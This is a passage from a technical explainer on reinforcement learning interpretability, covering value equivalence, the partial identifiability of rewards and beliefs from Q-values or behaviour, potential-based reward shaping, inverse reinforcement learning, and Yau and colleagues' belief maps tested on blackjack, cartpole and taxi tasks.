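These three numbers add up to zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1. Multiplying each number by its own reward and adding the results also gives zero, so the average reward doesn't change. For rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the proportions are (5, −10, 5), so for every percentage point the best outcome gains, the worst also gains one and the middle outcome loses two. This is the same line of solutions as for the drone.

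An outcome that brings the reward r forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so changing the discount factor γ multiplies the value of all three outcomes by the same factor. If the shift didn't affect their average value under one discount factor, it doesn't under any other. A different policy can change how often the agent takes the action, but not what the outcomes are worth. Every policy and every discount factor therefore gives the same values before and after the shift. If the three rewards are equal, the values leave two dimensions of the outcome probabilities undetermined instead of one.

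The proof holds for any single reward function in this environment, but not for every environment. If the outcomes lead to further choices, a second policy may raise one outcome's value relative to the others, which gives the observer a new equation. Training on several reward functions provides new equations more reliably, and Letcher and colleagues use it to recover a unique transition model under certain conditions.

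### Value equivalence

Researchers who build planning programs had already studied transition models that differ but give the same values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the relation using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. A policy and a model, which consists of rewards and transition probabilities, turn v into a new function:

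(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′) ]

This calculation is the Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. If the set of functions includes a policy's value function, both models give that policy the same values, because the update leaves the correct value function unchanged.

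Under this definition, whether two models are equivalent depends on the chosen sets. Two models of the drone with different values of t are equivalent for any function that assigns the depot a number halfway between those it assigns the other two outcomes, but not for a function that assigns 1 to losing the parcel and 0 to everything else. With that function, the update for flying is 5 + γt, which would immediately reveal t.

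As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. If the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model is left. But Grimm and colleagues show that adding a weighted sum of functions already in the set excludes no further models. An observer would therefore learn nothing new about the drone from a second value function that was double the first.

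Grimm and colleagues also calculate how fast the set of models shrinks when the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions, the equivalent models have at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

free dimensions. On the grid of 25 squares, four policies are enough, each of which always takes a different one of the four actions. Together with 25 independent functions they bring the limit down to 25 × (100 − 100) = 0, so only the true model is left. An observer of an ordinary agent has just one value function.

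### Squares at the same distance from the goal

Different expected futures can have the same value even when nothing is left to chance. Letcher and colleagues describe a maze in which each action has only one possible result and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The best policy takes the shortest route, so the value of a cell d steps from the goal is γᵈ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, every cell three steps away has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729.

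If an action has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656, the observer can infer that it takes the agent to a cell three steps from the goal, but not which one. On a large open grid with moves in four directions, 12 cells lie three steps from the goal and 40 lie ten steps away. Cells at the same distance have the same value, so the farther the agent is from the goal, the less the value narrows down its position.

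Knowing that actions lead only to neighbouring squares greatly narrows the futures that fit the agent's values. If the agent is two squares to the right of the goal and two above it, only two of its neighbours are three steps from the goal. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot rule out a model in which the same action transports the agent to a square three steps away on the far side of the goal. That model would be absurd for a maze, but it gives exactly the right values. The problem would disappear if slightly different rewards gave every square its own value.

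The way an agent represents its values can add to the ambiguity. Some agents group similar states and give each group a single value. Grimm and colleagues point out that such an agent cannot distinguish between two models with the same probabilities of moving between groups. If an agent learned one value for each room of a building, its values would not show where in a room it expected to be.

### Why planning programs benefit

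A planning program uses a transition model to work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. Designers have usually trained such models to predict the next state as accurately as possible. But *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that much of what a model predicts may be irrelevant to value. In a driving game, for example, a model might use so much of its capacity to predict how clouds move that it has too little left to predict how other cars move.

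Value equivalence lets designers leave details such as the clouds out of a model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes this as disregarding aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task. Any two models that are equivalent for the policies and functions used in planning will lead to the same plans, so a designer can choose whichever is easier to store or learn. For a drone that only maximises its average reward, a sure trip to the depot and an even gamble between the customer and a lost parcel are interchangeable, so a planner can confuse them without reducing that average.

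Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on three small problems: moving around a grid divided into four rooms, playing a simple game called "catch", and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They collected experience by choosing actions at random and used it to train two kinds of model. One kind learned to predict the observed next states, while the other learned to produce the right Bellman updates for a selected set of functions. They then used each model to find a policy and tested it in the actual environment.

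The researchers used the value functions of randomly generated policies as the selected set for the four rooms and catch. The models trained on updates led to better policies in every comparison, especially when the researchers tightly restricted the models' capacity. Models trained on updates also did much better overall in further tests with neural networks on catch and the pole-balancing problem. One of the researchers' proofs helps explain these results by showing that, even when some model within the allowed capacity gives exactly the right updates, the model that best predicts the next states may not give them.

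A much larger example is MuZero, which plays board games and Atari video games. It plans with a model it learns itself, whereas its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, groups it with methods that build an abstract model in which planning is equivalent to planning in the real environment. The model doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like, so its internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

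MuZero's model may not even predict values reliably in general. Grimm and colleagues had suggested that MuZero trains on enough policies and functions to approximately cover what planning requires, which might explain its strong performance. However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the learned model is generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and is less accurate the more a policy differs from the one that gathered the training data. This makes the model especially unreliable for estimating what would have happened if the program had played differently, because doing so means evaluating those unfamiliar policies.

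### Why explanations suffer

An observer may care about details that a planner can safely ignore. Suppose the drone can take two equally long routes to a customer, one of them over a school playground, and the drone's rewards do not depend on the route. The two routes then have the same value, so a planner has no reason to distinguish them, but people at the school would want to know which one the drone was going to take.

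One could reply that this does not matter if the question is what the agent is aiming at. The drone gains nothing extra from either route, so flying over the playground is not the purpose of the trip. In the maze, the observer knows where the reward is and can be confident that the agent is heading there, even if its path is uncertain.

That reply does not work for the three outcomes of the drone's flight, because they have different rewards. If t is 0, the values describe a drone flying to the depot. If t is 0.5, they describe a drone that never goes to the depot, and the natural reading is that it is trying to reach the customer and accepts an even chance of losing the parcel. An observer who knows every reward and Q-value still cannot tell which description is correct.

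## Why different rewards can give the same value or the same behaviour

The observer in the previous section knew an agent's rewards and tried to infer its expectations. Often, though, the rewards are unknown. Someone who downloads a trained agent may have its Q-values but not its reward function, and someone who studies an animal sees only its behaviour. Suppose first that the observer knows the transition model, the policy and the discount factor, and that the agent's expectations are correct.

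### Recovering the average reward

As in the corridor, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the average reward for each action:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side, because the value of each state follows from its Q-values and the policy. For example, when the can-collecting robot is on low charge, searching has a Q-value of 4 and is equally likely to lead to low charge (value 4) or high charge (value 8). The average reward for the search is therefore 4 − 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8) = 1.

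This is correct, but the robot never receives a reward of 1 for that search. It receives 5 if it finds cans and −3 if the battery runs flat, and the calculation gives only the average of the two. The same is true of any action with more than one possible result. Suppose an action ends the run at A or B with equal probability and has a Q-value of 5.

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Q-value | Preferred result |
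|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Neither |

The observer knows exactly what the agent expects, but not which result it would prefer. Likewise, the robot would have the same Q-table if it lost 3 for finding cans on low charge and gained 5 for being rescued. The Q-table doesn't require cans to always be worth the same, though the observer might assume they are.

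Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a change a redistribution over next states. They prove that Q-values determine the reward function except for such redistributions. If two reward functions give the same average reward for every action in every state, they have the same Bellman equations. Those equations have only one solution, so the Q-values are the same. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same Q-values, subtracting the average discounted value of the next state gives the same average rewards. The rewards for an action with n possible next states can therefore vary in n − 1 dimensions without changing the Q-values, and the rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

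The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Designers can always write a task in this form by adding states, such as the "battery flat" state suggested earlier. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer may have no data about the added states. Assuming that the reward ignores the next state would then be a claim about the agent that could be wrong.

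### When the environment changes

Redistributing rewards does not change which policy is best, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets a better battery, so that a search on low charge runs it flat only 10% of the time. With rewards of 5 for cans and −3 for a rescue, the average reward for that search rises from 1 to 4.2, and the robot should search when its charge is low. With the two rewards swapped, the average falls to −2.2, and the robot should recharge. An observer could therefore tell the two reward functions apart by changing the battery and letting each robot learn again.

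The same fact makes it risky to infer rewards in one environment and rely on them in another. Skalse and colleagues show that for every action whose transition probabilities change, even slightly, rewards that fit the old Q-values can have any average under the new probabilities. Rewards of 1,001 for cans and −999 for a rescue also average 1 when the two are equally likely, but if the chance of finding cans rises to 51%, the average becomes 21. The result depends on allowing rewards of any size. If the observer knew that every reward lay between −10 and 10, the same change could move the average by at most 0.18.

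### Rewards that guide a learner

Other changes to the rewards alter the Q-values but not the behaviour, and designers make such changes deliberately. An agent rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping backfires; for example, an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards the goal, but no penalty for stepping away, can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth.

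Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

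[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to nothing. If it does end, the final state must have a potential of zero. The return from any state s therefore falls by Φ(s) no matter what the agent does, and taking averages gives

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

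The values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best, even if the potentials are a poor guide to the goal. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

### A corridor where every value is zero

The corridor from earlier has a reward of 10 for the last step and optimal values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the agent can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves it where it is. This doesn't change the optimal values, since waiting only delays the reward. Suppose the designer then uses those values as the potentials.

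| State | Potential | New reward for stepping forward | New reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 |
| s₁ | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| s₂ | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

Every state has an optimal value of zero, meaning the agent can get at most zero total reward from it. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, that this choice of potential always has that result. The agent still walks straight to the end, because waiting gives it a negative reward in every state.

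The peak of a value function is not always the agent's destination, although people often read a map of values that way. In the original corridor, the values do rise towards the rewarded step. After shaping, the values are all equal, but the agent takes the same route. A designer can even move the peak to the start by choosing potentials of −1.9, 9 and 10, which give the three states values of 10, 0 and 0. The agent still leaves the start immediately, because stepping forward from s₀ now earns 10.

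Such maps can arise in ordinary training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses potentials that estimate how close each state is to the goal and improves them throughout training. The value map flattens as these potentials approach the optimal values, so good guidance can remove the peak that an observer would look for.

Shaping does preserve the differences in value between actions in the same state. Waiting in s₀ is 0.81 worse than stepping forward under both sets of rewards. These differences explain the agent's choices, but they are consistent with both an agent that gains 10 for finishing and one that is only penalised for waiting. An observer who has the Q-table and the transition model can tell these agents apart, because the formula for the average reward gives different results for them. For the shaped agent, the observer would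 correctly conclude that finishing gives no reward, even though the designer added the shaping to help the agent finish.

The zero potential at the end is essential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a constant to every reward is the same as using a constant potential, and so can change the best policy in tasks that end. If the designer adds 2 to every reward in the original corridor, walking straight to the end is worth 8.1 + 2 × 2.71 = 13.52, but waiting forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the agent never finishes.

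### What behaviour alone reveals

An observer without Q-values has to infer the agent's rewards from its actions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers use it to study animal behaviour and to learn reward functions from human demonstrations.

If the agent always takes a best action, its behaviour reveals very little about its reward. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Assuming that the agent would sometimes take each action that ties for best rules out this reward, but many others still fit. In the corridor, an agent that always steps forward might lose 0.81 or 1,000 by waiting.

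Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal policy generally does not show how the agent would rank the other policies. It always does so only in a task with one state and two actions. With three actions, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as rewards of 3, 1 and 2, but the second-best action is different.

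Agents that choose partly at random reveal more, because how often they take an action depends on how good it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus equal to a number λ times the entropy of their action probabilities, which measures how unpredictable their choices are. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q includes future bonuses. If an agent following this policy takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their Q-values differ by λ log 4, or about 1.39λ.

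The observer can therefore calculate the differences between Q-values in the same state, but not their overall level. Cao and colleagues show that this level could be anything. For any value function v, exactly one reward function gives the agent both the observed policy and those values:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The last two terms are the average effect of potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, so this is the same ambiguity as before. Counting gives the same answer. A task with n states and k actions has nk rewards, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers correspond to the values of the n states.

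Any value map v is therefore compatible with the agent's behaviour. For example, v can be zero everywhere, which describes an agent that is rewarded for the actions themselves and has no interest in the future. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume something similar.

### Adding a second agent

Cao and colleagues propose observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors or environments. In the corridor, the original rewards and the shaped ones give the same behaviour when γ is 0.9. Under the original rewards, a second agent with γ = 0 steps forward half the time, because neither action in s₀ earns an immediate reward. Under the shaped rewards, waiting earns 0.81 less than stepping forward, so if λ is 1 this agent steps forward about 69% of the time. Observing both agents would therefore show which rewards they have.

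The general condition is that the following equation holds for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant:

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

The symbols with tildes belong to the second agent. Each side is a change to the rewards that one agent's behaviour would not reveal. The condition means that only a constant change would go undetected in both agents' behaviour, so the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two agents are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered rewards. They also assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, so the theorem does not determine how a reward varies with the next state.

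A different discount factor can thus help an observer infer rewards, although Letcher and colleagues' example in the previous section showed that it may not help an observer infer transition probabilities. But Skalse and Abate prove that rewards inferred from an agent with one discount factor may lead to the wrong policy under another, except in tasks where actions don't affect the next state. The inferred rewards rank all policies correctly if the discount factor and the environment stay the same and the agent chooses in the assumed random way.

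### When beliefs are unknown too

So far, the observer has known the agent's implied transition model. If both that model and the rewards are unknown, the formula for the average reward can't rule out any transition model. The observer can insert any model, and the formula will return rewards that make the Q-table exactly right.

In the original corridor, where the agent can only step forward, its three values of 8.1, 9 and 10 fit many different beliefs about what a step does.

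| What the agent believes a step does | Reward in s₀ | Reward in s₁ | Reward in s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it forward, and ends the run from s₂ | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ends the run immediately | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Leaves it where it is forever | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Moves it backwards, or nowhere from s₀ | 0.81 | 1.71 | 1.9 |

The first agent has to get through the corridor to receive any reward. The second expects a reward at once, so it has no reason to care about the rest of the corridor. The third expects a steady reward for staying put. On the previous section's five-by-five grid, the Q-table removed 100 of the 2,400 free dimensions in the transition model when the rewards were known. It removes none when the rewards are unknown, because any change in beliefs can be offset by a change in rewards that leaves the Q-values the same.

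An observer who assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct may mistake a false belief for a preference. The early searches of the pessimistic robot from the previous section mostly ran its battery flat. Suppose its values imply that a search on low charge drains the battery 75% of the time. The Q-value of that search is then 2.5 instead of 4. An observer who uses the true figure of 50% will calculate an average reward of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and conclude that such searches bring more penalty than reward. Their average reward is actually 1, and the robot avoids them because it overestimates the risk.

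### Probability and utility

Decision theorists face a similar problem when they try to infer a person's beliefs from choices. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 if she falls ill next year and one that pays £100 if she stays well. She might think the two equally likely and value the money equally either way. Or she might think illness has a 20% chance and expect money to be four times as useful if she is ill, which would also make her indifferent because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. More generally, the predicted choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of an event, divide the utility of every outcome under that event by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities so that they still add up to 1.

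Leonard Savage's standard theory, published in 1954, avoids this by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever else happens. Karni and Schmeidler drop that assumption in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. Under their axioms, a person's choices still maximise expected utility but no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. They offer an economic argument for selecting one set.

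Later work gets a unique answer by using more information. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises Karni and Schmeidler's main result, adds a second set of preferences over lotteries that specify the chance of each combination of event and prize. The woman might compare a 10% chance of being ill with an extra £100 against a 40% chance of being well with an extra £100, with everything else equal. Because the probabilities are given, her answer depends only on how useful the money is in each case. Her choices between ordinary bets then reveal her beliefs, as long as both sets of preferences agree about the prizes within each event.

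But the extra information must be about the person. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* compares two systems of this kind and finds that one depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it does not guarantee a unique belief. The paper also argues that even when a person's preferences appear to satisfy the usual assumption, the unique probability it produces can misrepresent her beliefs.

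An ordinary Q-learning agent cannot evaluate a hypothetical lottery, because it cannot take a stated probability as input. An observer would need another source of information about its rewards or beliefs.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Any method that infers rewards from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an account of how an agent's rewards and its beliefs about the environment lead to its actions. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, optimising the inferred rewards may produce the wrong policy if the model assumes transition probabilities even slightly different from those the agent acts on. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

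An alternative is to learn the rewards and the behavioural model together. Skalse and Abate describe a theoretical analysis of this approach by Armstrong and Mindermann, who assumed that the learner observes a single stream of behaviour and prefers the simplest overall combination of rewards and behavioural model. Under these assumptions, there are always several degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but are useless as explanations. For example, an agent that tries its best to maximise a reward acts exactly like one that tries its best to minimise the negative of that reward, and the second description is almost as simple as the first.

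Shah and colleagues instead tried learning the behavioural model and the rewards in two separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties. Separating the steps helps only if the observer can first determine the behavioural model, for example from a task whose rewards are already known. This would work for the pessimistic robot. An observer who knows that cans have a reward of 5 and a rescue has a reward of −3 can write the Q-value of searching on low charge as 2.5 = 7p + 1 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of finding cans and 7 and 1 are the total values of the two outcomes. Solving this gives p = 0.25, the robot's mistaken belief.

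## Recording the agent's expected futures while it learns

Each Q-learning update uses the state that followed the agent's action, but the finished Q-table does not record that state. Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a second table alongside its Q-values, which they call a belief map. An observer can use it to look up the future states and actions each value is based on.

A belief map is a table H of expected discounted visits. The agent updates H whenever it updates a Q-value, using the same transition and learning rate. H and the Q-table therefore reflect the same experience, including any bad luck during training.

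### Two updates from one experience

The Q-learning version uses the earlier rule for learning visits, with the next action set to m, the one with the highest Q-value in the next state s′:

H(s,a; x) ← H(s,a; x) + α [ 1(x = (s,a)) + γH(s′,m; x) − H(s,a; x) ]

Because m comes from the Q-table, the map reflects the plan of taking the action with the highest current Q-value, even if the agent is about to explore by taking a different one.

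The can-collecting robot's first two training steps show what the map adds. The robot searches and finds five cans, then recharges. As before, α is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and every entry starts at zero.

| Step | New Q-value | New entries in that action's row of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Search on high charge | 0.5 | 0.1 for searching on high charge |
| Recharge on low charge | 0.025 | 0.1 for recharging, 0.005 for searching on high charge |

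The map shows that the Q-value of 0.025 comes from a later search on high charge, because recharging itself earns nothing and 0.005 × 5 = 0.025.

The Monte Carlo version counts the visits that actually followed in a finished run. If the run visits the pairs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the update for the first pair is

H(x₀; x) ← H(x₀; x) + α [ 1(x = x₀) + γ1(x = x₁) + γ²1(x = x₂) + … − H(x₀; x) ]

If the robot searches, recharges and searches again before the run ends, the target for the first search is 1.25 visits to searching and 0.5 to recharging. Multiplying these visits by their rewards gives the run's return, 1.25 × 5 = 6.25. Unlike the Q-learning version, this map includes the agent's exploratory actions.

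In their *Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield extend the method to double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables because ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values. When the agent updates one table, it uses that table to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. Each table has its own belief map, and the update for one map uses the expected visits from the other map.

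### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action a⁰ to action a¹, Yau and colleagues subtract one row of the map from the other:

G(s,a⁰,a¹) = H(s,a⁰) − H(s,a¹)

Positive entries mark pairs that the agent expects to visit more after a⁰, and negative entries mark pairs it expects to visit more after a¹. For example, a fully trained robot might recharge when its charge is low, and we could ask why it searches instead of waiting when its charge is high.

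| Later action | Visits after searching | Visits after waiting | Difference | Difference × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on high charge | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Wait on high charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Recharge on low charge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3, the difference between the Q-values of 8 and 5. The robot searches because it expects 0.8 more discounted searches, which adds 4, and one fewer wait, which subtracts 1. It also expects to recharge slightly more often, but that doesn't affect its preference.

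Both rows assume that the agent returns to its usual plan after the first action. The map therefore cannot show what would happen if the robot waited ten times in a row.

Subtracting also removes what the two futures share, which makes the explanation shorter but not necessarily better. The user study *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and that the complete ones never did worse, at least when they were reasonably short. A full row of a belief map can have thousands of entries, so this result may not apply to it.

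### Why the map and the values agree

R is the list of rewards for every state-action pair. H(s,a)·R is the sum of the entries in the map's row for (s,a), each multiplied by the matching reward. Yau and colleagues call the map consistent with the Q-table if H(s,a)·R = Q(s,a) for every state and action. Under their Theorem 2, the map and the Q-table remain consistent throughout training if both start at zero.

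The proof is by induction on the number of updates. At the start, every entry is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero. Now suppose the tables are consistent before some update. Multiplying the updated row of the map by the rewards gives

(1 − α) H(s,a)·R + α [ r(s,a) + γH(s′,m)·R ]

Because the tables were consistent, H(s,a)·R is the old Q(s,a) and H(s′,m)·R is Q(s′,m). The expression is therefore

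(1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + γQ(s′,m) ]

Since m has the highest Q-value in s′, this equals the new Q(s,a) under Q-learning. The other rows haven't changed, so the tables are still consistent. (The published proof omits the last γ, but this doesn't affect the result.) For Monte Carlo learning, the target visits multiplied by the rewards give the return from the run, and the rest of the argument is the same.

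The argument requires a separate entry for each pair, so it covers only tabular learning. It also requires the state and action to determine the reward. The robot's search on low charge violates this condition because its reward can be either 5 or −3. If the robot's first such search finds cans while every entry is still zero, its Q-value rises to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The matching entry in the map rises to 0.1, and multiplying that by the average reward of 1 gives only 0.1. Over many searches the two values move closer together, but they don't agree at every step. The separate "battery flat" state suggested earlier would restore exact agreement.

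Starting at zero is a convenience. Designers sometimes set the initial Q-values high to encourage exploration, which would leave a gap between Q and H·R. If D(s,a) is that gap, each update changes it to

(1 − α) D(s,a) + αγD(s′,m)

If γ is below 1 and the agent keeps updating every pair, the gap shrinks towards zero. Yau and colleagues also note that a randomly initialised map eventually becomes accurate.

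The proof assumes nothing about how the environment works. It holds even if the transitions are unrepresentative or the states leave out something important, so it cannot show that the expectations in the map are correct.

### What agreement leaves open

Many maps satisfy H·R = Q. In the corridor, where only the last step has a reward, the correct row for s₀ is 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A row of 1, 0 and 0.81 also satisfies the equation, but it describes an agent that reaches the end without passing through the middle.

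The problem remains even with more rewards. In the standard version of cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, every step earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, consistency requires only that the entries in a row add up to the expected number of remaining steps. Those steps could all be near the centre of the track or all near its edge.

Unlike the other consistent maps, the map from training records how the agent arrived at its Q-values. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the rewards the agent received in training, plus what remains of its starting value. The updates to H record the weight each state-action pair received. An entry of 0.005 for a later search means such searches contributed 0.005 times their reward to the value. The other maps give the right total but may attribute it to events that had nothing to do with it.

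The rule for updating the map doesn't specify how to break ties between actions with equal Q-values. In the two-branch example from Theorem 1, with an extra state added before the choice, the agent might always take the upper branch when the values tie, while the code that updates the map picks the lower one. Every update would still meet the proof's requirements, because both actions have the highest Q-value. But the map for the earlier state would describe the lower branch, which the agent never takes. The update code and the agent therefore need to break ties in the same way.

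Yau and colleagues write that their proofs rule out attributing an incorrect intention to an agent that uses tables. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees only that the map adds up to the right values. The agent never uses the map to act, so deleting it would not change the agent's behaviour. "Belief" is a reasonable name if it means the expectations that went into the values, but an entry can still partly reflect a plan that the agent has since abandoned.

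### Replacing the tables with networks

For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the Q-values and another to estimate the map. The second network learns from the same kind of target as before, which is one visit to the current pair plus the discounted visits expected after the next action with the highest estimated Q-value.

The two networks start from random parameters, so the first step of the induction fails. The later steps also fail because adjusting a network's parameters for one state changes its outputs for others. The Q-network might assign two similar positions the same value while the map network fails to distinguish them from a third. The map is now a second predictor, trained on the same experience but with its own errors.

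An observer can still multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-network's output. A large difference shows that at least one network is wrong, but a small one is weaker evidence that both are right, since many incorrect maps would pass this test. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that when networks are used, an explanation could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, which could lead to harmful corrections or to blaming the wrong party after an accident.

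### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the method on three standard problems. The settings below are for the tabular Q-learning agents.

| Task | What the state contains | Actions | Learning rate | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | Player's total, dealer's visible card, whether the player has an ace that can count as 11 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cartpole | One of 162 combinations of cart position and speed and pole angle and speed | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
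| Taxi | One of 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger location and destination | 6 | 0.4 | 1 in the main paper, 0.9 in the supplement |

The blackjack agent played 500,000 hands of a simplified game in which it could only "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop). Sticking has no fixed reward because the result depends on the dealer's hidden cards. To make the theorem apply, the researchers therefore added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

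Yau and colleagues looked at the map for a player with a total of 10 against a dealer showing 7. After a hit, the map has one peak at the starting total, which every future includes, and another at 20. The second peak makes sense because four of the thirteen ranks count as ten, so a hit on 10 has about a 31% chance of reaching 20. They conclude that the agent intends to keep hitting until its total is high enough. In a second comparison, for an agent trained with Monte Carlo updates, the player has 17 against a dealer's 9. The map shows a much greater chance of losing after a hit, and in the real game a hit on 17 without a usable ace goes bust about 69% of the time.

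In cartpole, the researchers divided the four continuous measurements into 3, 3, 6 and 3 ranges, giving the 162 states. Multiplying the map by the rewards reproduced the Q-table apart from floating-point errors. This match is a good check on the code, but the theorem guarantees it for any correct implementation, so it is not separate evidence that the maps describe the agent's expectations.

The supplement also compares the two actions in one cartpole state, number 79, for two agents. In the Monte Carlo agent's map, moving right is better because moving left risks drifting towards the edges, while in the Q-learning agent's map, moving left is better because moving right can lead to failure. Both explanations could be right, since the agents may act differently afterwards and each of the 162 states covers many physical positions. But an observer who saw only one might mistake it for a fact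 about the pole, when it depends on the agent's training.

The taxi has to collect a passenger on a small grid and drive to a destination. Early in a journey, the map shows several overlapping routes, including the trips to and from the passenger. As the taxi moves, these narrow to a single shortest path. Yau and colleagues read the strength of the colour as the agent's confidence that it will visit a square. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a visit that is certain to happen in 13 steps counts as only 0.25, so a square may be faint because it is far off, even if the agent is sure to visit it.

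The values that Yau and colleagues report make it possible to work out which discount factor the taxi agents used. In the standard task, each step costs 1 and delivering the passenger earns 20. With k steps before the delivery, the value is therefore

20γᵏ − (1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

For γ = 0.9 and k = 5, this is 7.7147, exactly the highest value the paper gives for one of the tabular agent's positions. With no discounting it would be 15. The tabular agent therefore used a discount factor of 0.9, as the supplement states. The neural network agent's values of 14.9908 and 14.9858 in a similar position fit a factor of 1.

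The value of 7.7147 comes from the position, mentioned earlier, where Yau and colleagues found two equally good plans. The taxi could move east, with a value of 7.7147, or south, with a value of 7.0777, and the map shows a separate route for each. Even one extra step would lower a fully learned value to 5.94, a much larger drop than the 0.637 between these two, so the southern route is probably just as short and the agent has had less practice with it. An observer who could see only the Q-values would not know that the two actions belonged to separate routes.

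Another comparison was less useful because the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was, so there was no alternative route to show. Yau and colleagues call this a failure case. The neural network's comparisons were "noticeably fuzzier" than the tabular agent's, although the researchers found the apparent intentions similar.

### Simulating the policy instead

The main alternative to a belief map is to simulate the policy and see what happens. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate the agent for a fixed number of steps, training a transition model if they don't have the true one. Separate classifiers then translate the states and actions into terms a person would use, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap".

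They also let a person propose an alternative plan, for example by asking why the agent moves up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall. To build this plan, they add a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

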